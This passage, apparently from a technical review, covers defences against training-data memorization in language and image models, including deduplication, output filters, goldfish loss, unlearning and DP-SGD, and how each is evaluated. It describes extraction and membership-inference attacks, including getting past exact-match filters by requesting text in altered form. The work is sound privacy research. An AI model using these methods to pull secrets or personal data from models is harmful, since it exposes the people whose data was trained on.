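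The team published a later version of this work in January 2026. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026) reports that a copy with 10% of its text changed has 60–80% of the effect of an exact one, and that copies with half their content changed still contribute to memorization. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, found that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. A deduplication rule that suits a small model may therefore be too narrow for a large one.

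Deduplication also does not protect a secret that occurs only once, and the small network in *The Secret Sharer* memorized one from a single sentence. Deduplication is still worth doing because it reduces the cost of training and often improves the model. It is now a routine first step, but few researchers would treat it as sufficient.

### Exact-match output filters

Ippolito, Tramer and colleagues (2023) built an output filter that blocks every exact match with the training text, and showed in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that the model still leaked training text. Prompts that asked for the text in a slightly different style easily got around the filter, and sometimes the original prompt did too.

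If a user asks for a passage in capital letters, the output matches no string in the filter's index, but anyone can turn it back into the original. The model may also depart slightly from the original text without being asked. Llama 1 13B reproduced a sentence from *The Great Gatsby* with one punctuation mark changed, and a filter that looks for exact 50-token matches would let it through.

Filters can tolerate small differences, for example by ignoring case and punctuation. Each rule handles one kind of difference, and the developer has to decide in advance which changes still count as copying.

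### Near-verbatim copies

In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying an exact-match test misses. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in its training data, using the standard 50-token prefixes and suffixes. A near-verbatim match could differ from the original suffix by up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements. They also compared counting sequences whose greedy continuation matched with counting those whose total probability of a match was at least 0.1%.

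| Share of sequences extracted | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest count is more than four times the narrowest for the same model and text. Chance matches don't explain the difference, because all the rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 sequences that appeared on Wikipedia after the model's training data ended.

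The bottom-right figure is the hardest to calculate because it requires the combined probability of every near-copy. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants in which at most two tokens are replaced. Sampling from the model instead would take about 100,000 attempts per passage to estimate probabilities near the 0.1% threshold reliably.

Cooper and colleagues used a modified beam search, which follows only the most probable continuations. At each token before the last, it extends each of 20 partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the last token it keeps all the results, up to 800 complete continuations, and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the original. This works for memorized text because a 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.1% has a geometric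 mean probability of about 87% per token, so its tokens are seldom outside the model's top few choices. The search can miss some near-copies, so the sum is a lower bound on their total probability.

The difference can be very large for a single passage. For the *Gatsby* sentence with the changed punctuation mark, all the versions within five edits had a combined probability of at least 0.716, about five times that of the exact wording. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 sequences from the book passed the 0.1% threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero, because sampling was limited to the 40 most probable tokens at each step and at least one token of the original was not among them. The most extreme of the 1,606 had a near-verbatim probability of 86%. An exact-match filter would find almost nothing to block in that case, although a reader would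 recognise the novel at once. A typical edit was an extra space after a dash.

The undercount also grew with model size. Exact matching missed 76 sequences in Llama 2 7B that the looser count included, and 21 times as many in a model with ten times as many weights.

Near-verbatim counting suits novels and articles better than secrets, since all five edits could fall on a phone number.

The choice of measure can also decide whether a defence appears to work. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* tested a defence that steers a model's internal activations during generation. In one test with 145 sequences and eight attempts at each, the exact-match rate was zero even without the defence, so that measure could not show an improvement. But for 54% of the sequences, the undefended output shared at least half its tokens with the original, and steering reduced that figure to zero. Steering was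 less effective against other prompts. In one of the more favourable settings, it cut the success rate from 18.5% to 9.2%.

### The goldfish loss

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) tried to stop models from memorizing long passages verbatim. Their goldfish loss leaves a share of the tokens, for example one in four, out of the training loss. These tokens still serve as context for the ones that follow, but the model is never trained to predict them. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each dropped token without that training, and a wrong prediction usually takes the output away from the original text.

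Training must drop the same tokens each time the passage appears, or the model could learn from a later copy the tokens dropped from an earlier one. The method therefore uses the 13 preceding tokens to compute a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1, which is the same for every copy of the passage, and drops the next token if the number is below ¼.

The protection grows with the length of the passage. Suppose training drops one token in three, and the model gets each dropped token right with a probability of 0.95 and each memorized token with a probability of 0.999. It then recites 256 tokens correctly with a probability of 1%, compared with 77% after ordinary training. For 16 tokens the probabilities are 75% and 98%, so the method barely protects short strings.

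Hans and colleagues first tested an extreme case, training Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with ordinary training and none with the goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation. In a more realistic test, they trained a smaller model on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times. When the loss left out one token in three or four, the model's overlap with those passages was mostly indistinguishable from that of a model that never saw them. The method requires extra training, because when a quarter of the tokens are left out, the model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

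Later work confirmed the effect at larger scale. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found less verbatim recall in models with up to 8 billion weights, without worse results on standard tasks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) further trained existing models with 70 and 405 billion weights using the goldfish loss, which reduced exact copying to about the level for text outside the training data. Copying rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had already memorized the dropped tokens in its original training.

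The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes two released open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, that were trained with the goldfish loss on 15 trillion tokens. The training data included planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, repeated up to 128 times each. The average overlap between the models' continuations and the originals stayed at about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as for passages the models had never seen.

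The 70B model tended to repeat itself under greedy decoding, so the low overlap could have been due to poor output. With random sampling, the model wrote normally varied text and the overlap was still at the baseline, which makes the result much more convincing.

However, 22 of the 10,672 test passages had an overlap of at least 0.7, and all 22 came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. These texts occur all over the web with different line breaks and spacing, and such near-duplicates weaken this defence, as they do deduplication. Changing one token alters the pseudo-random numbers that follow, so training drops different tokens from each version, and the model learns the whole passage from the versions combined.

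The goldfish loss only partly protects against membership inference. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a simple attack based on the loss identified over 95% of members after ordinary training, and fewer than 10% after training with the goldfish loss with one token in three or four dropped. A stronger attack, which also takes into account how well a standard file compressor can shrink the text, still identified more than 60% after goldfish training. Hans and colleagues do not find this surprising, because most tokens of each document still take part in training, and they advise against relying on the method to stop membership inference.

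### Short secrets in fine-tuning data

The goldfish loss is poorly suited to protecting Adler's code. If each digit is a separate token and training drops one token in four from the loss, all four digits remain 32% of the time, and at least three remain 74% of the time. An attacker who lacks one digit needs at most ten guesses. If the code also appears in other emails after different words, training drops different digits in each, and the model can learn them all.

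Experiments with fine-tuning support this concern. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on student essays with names, phone numbers and email addresses, on clinical cases with patient identifiers, and on synthetic job applications. They measured memorization of only the sensitive parts, using up to four scores, and judged each model by the score that showed the largest leak. By this measure, models trained with the goldfish loss or most other standard adjustments leaked about as much as the undefended model.

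Early stopping helped more, but it helped least with rare secrets. In one experiment, the correct answer in 20 of 2,000 training examples was a random four-digit number that could not be predicted from any other text. The other 1,980 examples kept lowering the error on held-out data for several more passes, so training continued and the model saw the 20 numbers again in each pass. When training stopped at the lowest held-out error, the model had memorized the numbers almost perfectly. A validation curve that shows no overfitting is therefore poor evidence that a model has not memorized individual secrets.

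Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence that trains a reference model on one half of the data and the model for release on the other, and penalizes the second model wherever it gives a token more probability than the reference does. General patterns, such as the format of an email address, draw little penalty because both models can learn them. Adler's code is only in the second model's training data, so the penalty is large if that model gives the code more probability than the reference does.

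This method brought memorization of the 20 random numbers close to the level of an untrained model and raised the held-out loss by only a few thousandths of a nat (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With so few secrets, small differences between the best methods mean little. The released model learns directly from only half the data, and nobody has tested the method against an attacker who trains comparison models. Its designers call it an empirical defence and offer no formal guarantee.

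### Unlearning and text that returns

Developers who discover memorization after training can use unlearning. A common approach makes the tokens of the chosen records less probable, partly reversing the training on them, and trains the model further on other text to preserve its general abilities. The developer then checks that prompts that used to produce the records no longer do.

A model can pass this check and still reveal the secret. Suppose unlearning pushes the probability of 2893 after Adler's name far below 1 in 10,000. The model will almost never output the code, and the code's exposure score is zero because it ranks last among the 10,000 candidates. But an attacker who knows about the unlearning can rank the candidates and pick the last one. In their tests, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore count it as a leak if a defended model consistently ranks its training secrets below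 unseen ones.

Further training can also bring back text that a model has stopped producing. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families only on the works of the novelist Haruki Murakami, then tested them on 51 books by 32 other authors. The longest unbroken passage that the fine-tuned Gemini model copied from Min Jin Lee's *Pachinko* was 70 words, compared with 13 for the baseline. The effect varied by book, and the longest passage from Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* was 19 words, compared with 16 for the baseline. Murakami's works don't contain the text of *Pachinko*, so the models must have stored it before the fine-tuning.

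The experiment is indirect evidence about unlearning, because it tested whether ordinary fine-tuning brings out hidden text and did not first apply an unlearning method. It does show that a model's failure to reproduce a book is weak evidence that the book is gone from its weights. Text that an unlearning method only suppresses would be recoverable in the same way, and approximate methods come with no proof that they do more than suppress it. A developer who uses an approximate method should at least repeat the extraction tests after further training on unrelated text.

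Anyone can further train a model with public weights. The developers of Apertus therefore assumed that users could undo safeguards built into the model, so before training began they filtered the data to remove personal information and the work of authors who had opted out.

### Defences for image generators

Text-to-image models tend to copy when they receive particular captions, so many defences act on the prompt. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

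prediction used = u + s · (c − u),

where u is the prediction without the prompt, c the prediction with it, and s a number above 1. This is called guidance. For a memorized caption, the difference between c and u is unusually large from the first step, which provides a cheap warning before the image takes shape.

Early defences randomly changed every prompt, which also spoiled images that were never at risk. Later ones act only after the warning, adjusting the text embedding (the list of numbers that represents the prompt) until the difference falls below a threshold. A lower threshold prevents more copies but makes the image match the prompt less closely. Attention rescaling changes how strongly each word of the prompt influences the image. Another method steers generation away from the most similar training image, but it has to search the training set at every step.

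*Enhancing Privacy-Utility Trade-offs to Mitigate Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers away from the memorized image without searching for it. When the warning appears, the method uses a language model to generate up to 25 rewordings of the prompt and uses the first that falls below the threshold. For instance, "The No Limits Business Woman Podcast" became "The Empowered Business Woman's Podcast". The method also replaces u in the formula with the prediction for the original, memorized prompt.

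As a simplified example, treat each prediction as a single number. Suppose u is 0, the memorized prompt gives 5, the reworded prompt gives 1, and s is 3. Ordinary guidance gives 0 + 3 · 5 = 15 with the memorized prompt and 0 + 3 · 1 = 3 with the reworded one. Using the memorized prediction as the starting point gives 5 + 3 · (1 − 5) = −7, which is on the opposite side of u from the copy.

Chen and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a standard set of 500 captions, most of which trigger copying. When images matched their prompts equally well, the method produced fewer copies than adjusting the embedding. Rewording alone left too many copies, and changing the starting point alone made images match their prompts less well. The improvement was clearly smaller for images that copied only part of a training image. If the warning does not appear, the model generates the image without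 any defence.

Other methods change the weights permanently. Some switch off or delete the neurons that seem responsible for a memorized image, and others fine-tune the model. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined what memorization remains after these methods are applied. They used software to separate the foreground, or main subject, of each picture from its background, and compared the whole image and each part with the training images. They generated five images for each of the 500 captions and compared every one with 498 known memorized images, about 1.2 million comparisons for each method.

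Most of the methods removed over 90% of whole-image copies and most copied backgrounds, but copied foregrounds persisted. For an artist or a person in a photograph, the foreground is the worst part to leave, because a copied character on a new background is still recognisable. The methods also tended to treat each caption as leading to one training image, but when Di and colleagues generated 20 images per caption, a single caption could lead to as many as 17 different training images.

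They therefore proposed NeMo-C, an extension of a neuron-removal method called NeMo. NeMo-C groups similar captions and switches off every neuron linked to any caption in the group. The next table compares it with NeMo, a second pruning method (Wanda) and a defence based on the warning signal (DetectMem). The copying score rises by 2 points when a full copy becomes an original image and by 0.5 when only the foreground remains copied, and it falls when new copying appears. Q-Align is an automatic rating of image quality.

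| Method | Reduction in copying (higher is better) | Image quality, Q-Align |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 4.02 |
| NeMo | 0.74 | 3.63 |
| DetectMem | 0.67 | 3.41 |
| Wanda | 0.79 | 3.55 |
| NeMo-C | 0.83 | 3.52 |

NeMo-C reduces copying most, but its images are slightly worse than NeMo's and Wanda's by this rating. On a second quality measure, NeMo-C and NeMo score almost the same (0.586 and 0.587), so the measured loss of quality from the extra protection also depends on the measure used.

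These results concern Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Researchers keep using it because they have a list of captions it memorized, and Di and colleagues know of no such list for newer models. When they tried the same captions on Stable Diffusion 3, it copied very little even without a defence. That may mean newer models copy less, or only that they memorized different images.

### The case for fewer accidental copies

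Text and image defences share a weakness because researchers develop them in the same way. A developer chooses a measure, such as exact matches of 50 tokens, and adjusts the defence until the measure falls. This process does not limit copying that the measure misses, such as a passage with one altered dash or a familiar figure on a new background. Testing with several measures, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do, makes leaks harder to miss, but an attacker can still look for copying that none of them detects.

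Defenders of these methods reply that many people who receive copied material never tried to extract it. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem from extraction by a motivated attacker. For example, a programmer might ask an assistant for a routine function and unknowingly receive someone else's licensed code. A defence that makes this rarer helps both the programmer and the code's owner, even if an expert could still extract the code.

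Hans and colleagues say the goldfish loss comes with no guarantees, and claim only that it makes ordinary sampling very unlikely to reproduce long passages. In its defence, they point out that it can resist memorization of a document that appears 100 times, when a DP guarantee for single documents would be very weak.

This reply is persuasive for books, articles and code, and the Apertus results show that the benefit can carry over to large released models. It is much less persuasive for Adler's code, because one successful attack is enough to expose a secret, and an attacker can try as many prompts as they like if the weights are public.

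## Experiments that compare empirical defences with differentially private training

An empirical defence has no proof of privacy, but it may allow a more useful model than differentially private training. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much an equally useful model trained with DP-SGD would leak. Aerni and colleagues made this comparison for five defences for image classifiers. They tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using so little noise that ε ranged from thousands to more than a hundred million. The formal guarantee is meaningless at such values, but DP-SGD still usually leaked several times less than defences of similar accuracy.

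### Three faults in earlier tests

Earlier tests averaged an attack's success over a whole dataset. To show what this can hide, Aerni and colleagues invented a defence called "name and shame", which publishes only whether one particular record was in the training data. It gives that record no protection, but protects all the others perfectly. In a test with 25,000 members, an attacker can therefore identify only one, a true-positive rate of 0.004%. Adding more members lowers the rate further, even though the one record is still exposed.

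Real models also expose some records far more than others. The team used 20,000 undefended classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and attacked them with LiRA, which compares a model's confidence on an image with that of other models, some trained with the image and some without it. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 4% of training images on average, but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images had wrong labels (people labelled "truck"), were ambiguous (a bird on a car) or showed something unusual (a boat on land). A model can hardly predict such labels from other images, just as it cannot predict Adler's code from other emails.

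Earlier tests also used weak attacks, or attacks that were not adapted to the defence. A defence can hide the signal that a standard attack uses while leaving other signals exposed.

The comparisons with DP were also unfair. None of the earlier evaluations included a DP-SGD classifier with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although ordinary training reaches about 94%. Evaluations typically kept ε at 8 or below, which greatly reduces accuracy. Aerni and colleagues argue that, because the rival defences offer no guarantee, evaluators should be free to use DP-SGD with settings that give no meaningful guarantee either.

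Training 20,000 models for every defence would be impractical, so the researchers planted 500 canaries and trained 64 models per defence. Each canary was in the training data of half the models, and the other 49,500 images were in all of them. This gives 16,000 guesses about non-members, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to 16 mistakes. Most of the canaries were images with random wrong labels, which were nearly as exposed as the single most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed real images would have understated that image's exposure, at 63% instead of 99.9%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few.

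### Five defences under adapted attacks

HAMP trains a classifier to be less confident and replaces the confidence scores it outputs with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on those scores, so it detected little leakage. Aerni and colleagues therefore ignored the scores, showed the model 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image, and recorded which ones it classified correctly. Models tend to classify more versions correctly for images they trained on.

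RelaxLoss reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level. Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains a first model on the private images and a second one only on synthetic images labelled by the first. The second model still learned many of the canaries' wrong labels, and standard LiRA was enough to detect this, even though the synthetic images do not look like the originals. DFKD's developers had used that difference as part of their argument for its privacy.

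SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, and the final model then learns each image's label only from the models that did not train on that image. Its designers proved that the first stage reveals nothing about an image if one queries it on that image alone, but the proof does not account for similar images. If the data contain two nearly identical photographs and one has a wrong label, models that trained on the mislabelled one can pass its label to the final model through the other. The attack's true-positive rate was 13.8% on mislabelled canaries without duplicates, 52.7% when each canary had a duplicate that was in the data half the time, and 99.7% when the duplicate was always there.

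The fifth defence is self-supervised learning, which trains most of the network without labels. Mislabelled images therefore make poor canaries, so the researchers planted ImageNet pictures that did not belong among the CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the part of the network trained without labels by measuring how similarly it represented two altered versions of the same picture.

The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. SimCLR and MoCo are two versions of self-supervised learning.

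| Method | Accuracy | Average image, standard attack | Canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3,600 | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸ | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |
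| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100% |

The stronger test also changes the ranking. DFKD looked like the best of the five defences on average images, but it was second worst on canaries, ahead of only RelaxLoss.

### How strong the result for DP-SGD is

The cleanest comparison is at about 88% accuracy, where DP-SGD exposed 2.7% of canaries and the best empirical defence, HAMP, exposed 28.5%. At 91.1% accuracy, DP-SGD exposed 9.5% of canaries. SELENA and DFKD, the defences closest to it in accuracy, exposed at least 5.5 times as many, although they were 1.8 and 0.7 points more accurate, respectively.

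DP-SGD loses its advantage at the top of the accuracy range. When Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to 91.8%, it exposed 63.2% of canaries, more than SELENA did at 92.9% accuracy. They think it may be impossible to combine very high accuracy with strong privacy on these data, because Feldman's theorem implies that the most accurate classifiers must memorize some rare examples.

SELENA was also tested under harder conditions than DP-SGD. Its canaries had duplicates in the training data, while those for DP-SGD were mislabelled images, out-of-place images and images of a single colour. With mislabelled canaries that had no duplicates, SELENA's figure was 13.8%, not far above DP-SGD's 9.5%, and SELENA was more accurate. Duplicates would probably have weakened DP-SGD too, but the study did not measure by how much. The factor of 5.5 therefore probably overstates the gap between the two methods.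 The tenfold gap at 88% accuracy does not have this problem.

The study also leaves out pretraining on public data. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuned models are less vulnerable to membership attacks than models trained from scratch, and that ordinary measures against overfitting can substantially reduce the attacks' success, especially when combined. A developer who starts from a public model may therefore need less protection from either kind of defence.

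### Why clipping and noise can help without a useful bound

At ε = 1.8 × 10⁸, the theorem rules out almost nothing. Even a version of "name and shame" that gives a false answer with probability e^(−180,000,000) satisfies the same guarantee. The low leakage must therefore come from something the proof does not account for.

The proof allows for an attacker who sees the noisy gradient sum at every step and knows all the other examples. In this training run, the noise in each direction had a standard deviation of 0.00625 times the clipping norm, so μ for a single step is 1/0.00625, or 160, compared with about 1.5 at ε = 8. Such an attacker could tell from one step whether a given image was in the batch. The attacker in the experiment saw only the finished model, after about 12,000 steps in which other images had also changed the weights.

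Clipping probably matters most for the images that are most exposed. Once a network fits most of its training data, typical images have small gradients, but a mislabelled image has a large one because the network still misclassifies it. Clipping that gradient to the maximum length removes much of the image's extra influence, and the added noise makes its remaining peculiarities harder to fit.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of clipping from that of noise. Shorter training may also have helped the 91.1% version, which made 16 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the undefended model. Shorter training cannot explain the 88% version's result, because that version also made 200 passes. Aerni and colleagues call for a theory of leakage on natural data because the existing analysis of DP-SGD is tight only for worst cases that may never occur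 in practice.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) tested four attacks on classifiers trained with DP-SGD. When the noise was as large as the clipping length, which gave an ε of about 6 to 9, all four did about as well as random guessing.

These experiments concern classifiers and membership inference. They do not show that the same ranking holds for generative models or for attempts to extract a secret.

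### Planted sentences in a text predictor

Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison on a generative model in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*. They considered a service that suggests the next words as people type and regularly retrains on its users' text. An attacker could plant an embarrassing sentence many times and wait for the service to suggest it to others.

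The researchers wrote 50 such sentences in ordinary words, so that software looking for names and numbers would miss them. One was about chip manufacturers and ended "we are close to a deal to fix pricing". They added the sentences to Reddit posts and fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million weights, on the combined text for one pass. A sentence counted as memorized if the model completed it with the correct last two words.

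| Training examples containing each sentence | Privacy method | Sentences completed | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None | 0 of 50 | 3.50 |
| 64 | None | 6 of 50 | 3.50 |
| 128 | None | 25 of 50 | 3.50 |
| 256 | None | 50 of 50 | 3.50 |
| 256 | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 0 of 50 | 3.78 |

Each of these training examples repeated the sentence four times, so at the highest setting it appeared 1,024 times in the training data. Like the results for classifiers, this result is a measurement. It does not follow from the theorem, because the group guarantee for 256 examples at ε = 8 provides no meaningful protection.

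The empirical defences did much worse than differentially private training. Removing names, dates and numbers protected only two sentences, both ending in a date or time. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, made little difference.

The penalty did help with an older type of network that the team trained from scratch. With 128 training examples per sentence, a strong penalty reduced the number of completed sentences from 46 to 10, but with 256 it reduced it only from 50 to 47. The strong penalty also raised the loss on new text by 0.24, nearly as much as DP-SGD raised DistilGPT2's. The two networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the result suggests that making a model worse does not by itself stop it from memorizing.

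### A membership attack on diffusion models

Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, tested DP-SGD on image generators with a new membership attack. They derived the attack from the perfect solution to diffusion training, which is a weighted average of the training images. At low noise, this average is almost identical to the image being tested if that image was in the training set, and usually some distance from it otherwise. Earlier attacks measured this distance.

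The distance can also be small for a new image that lies in the middle of several training images. If the training set consists of the numbers −1 and 1, the weighted average at 0 is 0, so 0 looks like a member. The new attack therefore also estimates how spread out the images behind the average are. It needs only the model's noise predictions at inputs the attacker chooses. On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, it identified 47% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, using 11 predictions per image, compared with 17% for the best earlier attack.

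To test DP-SGD, Do and Alabi trained generators on 1,000 celebrity photographs for 500 passes, with no person appearing among both the members and the non-members. The last column below gives the highest true-positive rate that ε alone permits.

| Training | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Limit from ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.869 | 22.4% | none |
| ε = 10 | 0.529 | 0.8% | 99.996% |
| ε = 4 | 0.515 | 1.2% | 55% |
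| ε = 1 | 0.517 | 0.4% | 2.7% |

Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a true-positive rate of 1%, and four older attacks also fell to about that level. The theorem practically guarantees such a result at ε = 1, but its bound at ε = 10 would have allowed near-certain identification.

Do and Alabi conclude that DP-SGD is a complete defence against membership inference on diffusion models, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. Their figures are averages over ordinary photographs, so one highly exposed photograph would barely change them, which is the fault that "name and shame" exposes. They also compare only attack success, not image quality, so a generator that had learned almost nothing about faces would score just as well. Theirs may have learned little, because 1,000 images are very few for training with DP from scratch. They tested no empirical defence, so their results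 cannot show whether one would have done as well at the same image quality.

### Clipping alone and clipping with noise

Noor, Lyu and Jiang separated the effect of clipping from that of noise in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026). They fine-tuned four language models with one to two billion weights on news classification, logical inference and listing the personal details in a text. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among the training examples, each after the text that had originally preceded it. Each address or number appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times.

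The experiment compared versions of each model trained without protection, with clipping alone, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5. The other settings stayed the same, and each run was repeated three times. The attacker prompted the model with the text before a secret, and the attack succeeded if the model's greedy output contained the secret.

| Model | 20 copies, unprotected | 20 copies, clipping | 50 copies, unprotected | 50 copies, clipping |
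|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.0% | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.7% | 5.7% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 6.3% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.0% |

Clipping often delayed extraction. In Gemma-2, for example, it cut the extraction rate for secrets with ten copies from 88% to 41%. But it gave no protection at 50 copies, and in Gemma-3 it made extraction more frequent, for unclear reasons. Clipping limits how far each copy can move the weights in one step. Over three passes, 50 copies can still move the weights 150 times in much the same direction, and clipping alone adds no noise to mask their combined effect.

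With DP-SGD, the researchers extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts, and sampling ten outputs per secret did not change this. The theorem again does not explain the result, because the group guarantee for 50 copies at ε = 5 is useless. If the 960 attempts on secrets with 50 copies were independent, zero successes would be good evidence that the true extraction rate for those secrets is below about 0.3%. But these attempts used the same 80 secrets in every model and run, so they were not fully independent. An attacker with better prompts or many more samples might also succeed more often.

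Clipping alone barely reduced accuracy, but adding noise reduced it a great deal. On the inference task, where guessing scores 33%, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 81% with clipping to 47% with DP-SGD, and VaultGemma's fell from 64% to 32%. A model that has learned so little from its training data will probably leak little of it. To meet Aerni and colleagues' requirement of equal accuracy, the experiment would need to measure how much an unprotected model leaks if its training stops when it is equally poor at the task. It does not include this comparison.

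Other runs in the study, with settings tuned for each model, partly address this doubt. At ε = 5, Gemma-2 scored 79% on the inference task, compared with 87% without DP. Its F1 score (a combined measure of completeness and correctness) for listing personal details was 0.96, compared with 0.995. The researchers still extracted none of the secrets, even at 50 copies, compared with 97.5% from the model trained without DP. The DP model had clearly learned to copy a phone number from a text in its prompt, but it did not reproduce the ones from its training data.

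Noor and colleagues also tested whether membership scores predict which secrets an attacker can extract. In the runs without noise, a recent membership score predicted extraction hardly better than chance (AUC 0.54), while the model's loss on the secret predicted it somewhat better (AUC 0.69). A defence that ranks well in membership tests, like those on the classifiers, may therefore rank differently against extraction.

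### Can a defence without proof be acceptable?

Computer security relies on many methods that nobody has proved secure. Aerni and colleagues cite AES, a standard cipher, and SHA-3, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints. The security of some slower alternatives provably depends on the difficulty of a well-studied mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, but developers usually prefer the faster methods. Paul Francis, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, uses the same comparison to defend research on empirical methods for anonymizing data. He thinks methods with formal guarantees have so far been less useful than hoped, and he recommends making designs public and rewarding friendly attackers.

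Damien Desfontaines, a consultant who blogs as Ted, rejects relying on empirical defences for AI models. In his account, researchers find a new way to extract training data, developers add a measure that seems to stop it, and soon a student publishes an attack that gets around it. Deduplication, regularization, output filters and instructions to the chatbot may make accidental leaks rarer and attacks slightly harder, but the model still holds the data, even when developers combine several of these measures.

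The experiments on classifiers largely support him. Earlier tests had made all five defences look much safer than they were, and some of the attacks that exposed them were simple. The comparison with ciphers is also weaker than it seems. Cryptographers can spend years attacking one fixed algorithm, and everyone who uses it benefits from their findings. But the protection from a training method depends on the data and the model, so a developer cannot simply rely on a test that somebody else ran on different data. SELENA's protection depended on whether a near-duplicate was present, and clipping reduced extraction in one language model and increased it in another.

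A defence can be useful without a meaningful guarantee, since DP-SGD with an ε in the millions has none and still beat most of the alternatives. The results do justify a higher standard of evidence for such defences, with attacks designed for each one, canaries that resemble the most exposed records, and a comparison with DP-SGD at the same accuracy. Of the five defences, only SELENA had any advantage by that standard, and only over the most accurate version of DP-SGD. SELENA and that version of DP-SGD each exposed more than half of their canaries, and Aerni and colleagues consider both unsuitable for critical uses.

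Ted accepts that guarantees and measurements can in principle complement each other, but warns in a post about synthetic data that existing privacy metrics have serious flaws. DP-SGD makes it easier to combine the two, because a developer can use the same software with little noise when copying is merely undesirable and with much more when the data are sensitive. However, calling both uses differentially private carries a risk, because a company could truthfully advertise a model trained at ε = 180 million that way even though all the evidence for its privacy would come from tests.

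## Why the same ε can go with different leakage, and what audits can detect

Two models trained with DP-SGD can have the same ε and be about equally useful, yet differ widely in how many secrets they reveal. Hu and colleagues found such differences at commonly used values of ε, from 1 to 16, and called this empirical privacy variance.

They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on 33,508 Enron emails, and Llama-2 models on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For each ε, they tried many combinations of batch size, number of training steps and learning rate (the factor that scales each change to the weights), and adjusted the noise so that every combination had the same ε. Some models might leak little only because they had learned little, so they kept only those that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement on held-out text.

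One of the three memorization scores, the adversarial compression ratio, divides the length of a secret by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model output it. If an 8-token prompt produces an employee's 32-token email signature, the ratio is 4. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model has stored the text, because the prompt is too short to spell it out. The program that searches for the prompt may miss a shorter one, so the measured ratio can be too low.

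To measure the verbatim memorization ratio, the tester gives the model the opening of a secret, samples ten continuations, and calculates the share that complete the secret exactly.

The third score, the attribute inference ratio, applies to TOFU, where the secret is the genre an invented author writes in. The tester asks the model for the genre ten times and counts the secret as revealed if any answer contains the right genre. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7b scored 13.5% by guessing.

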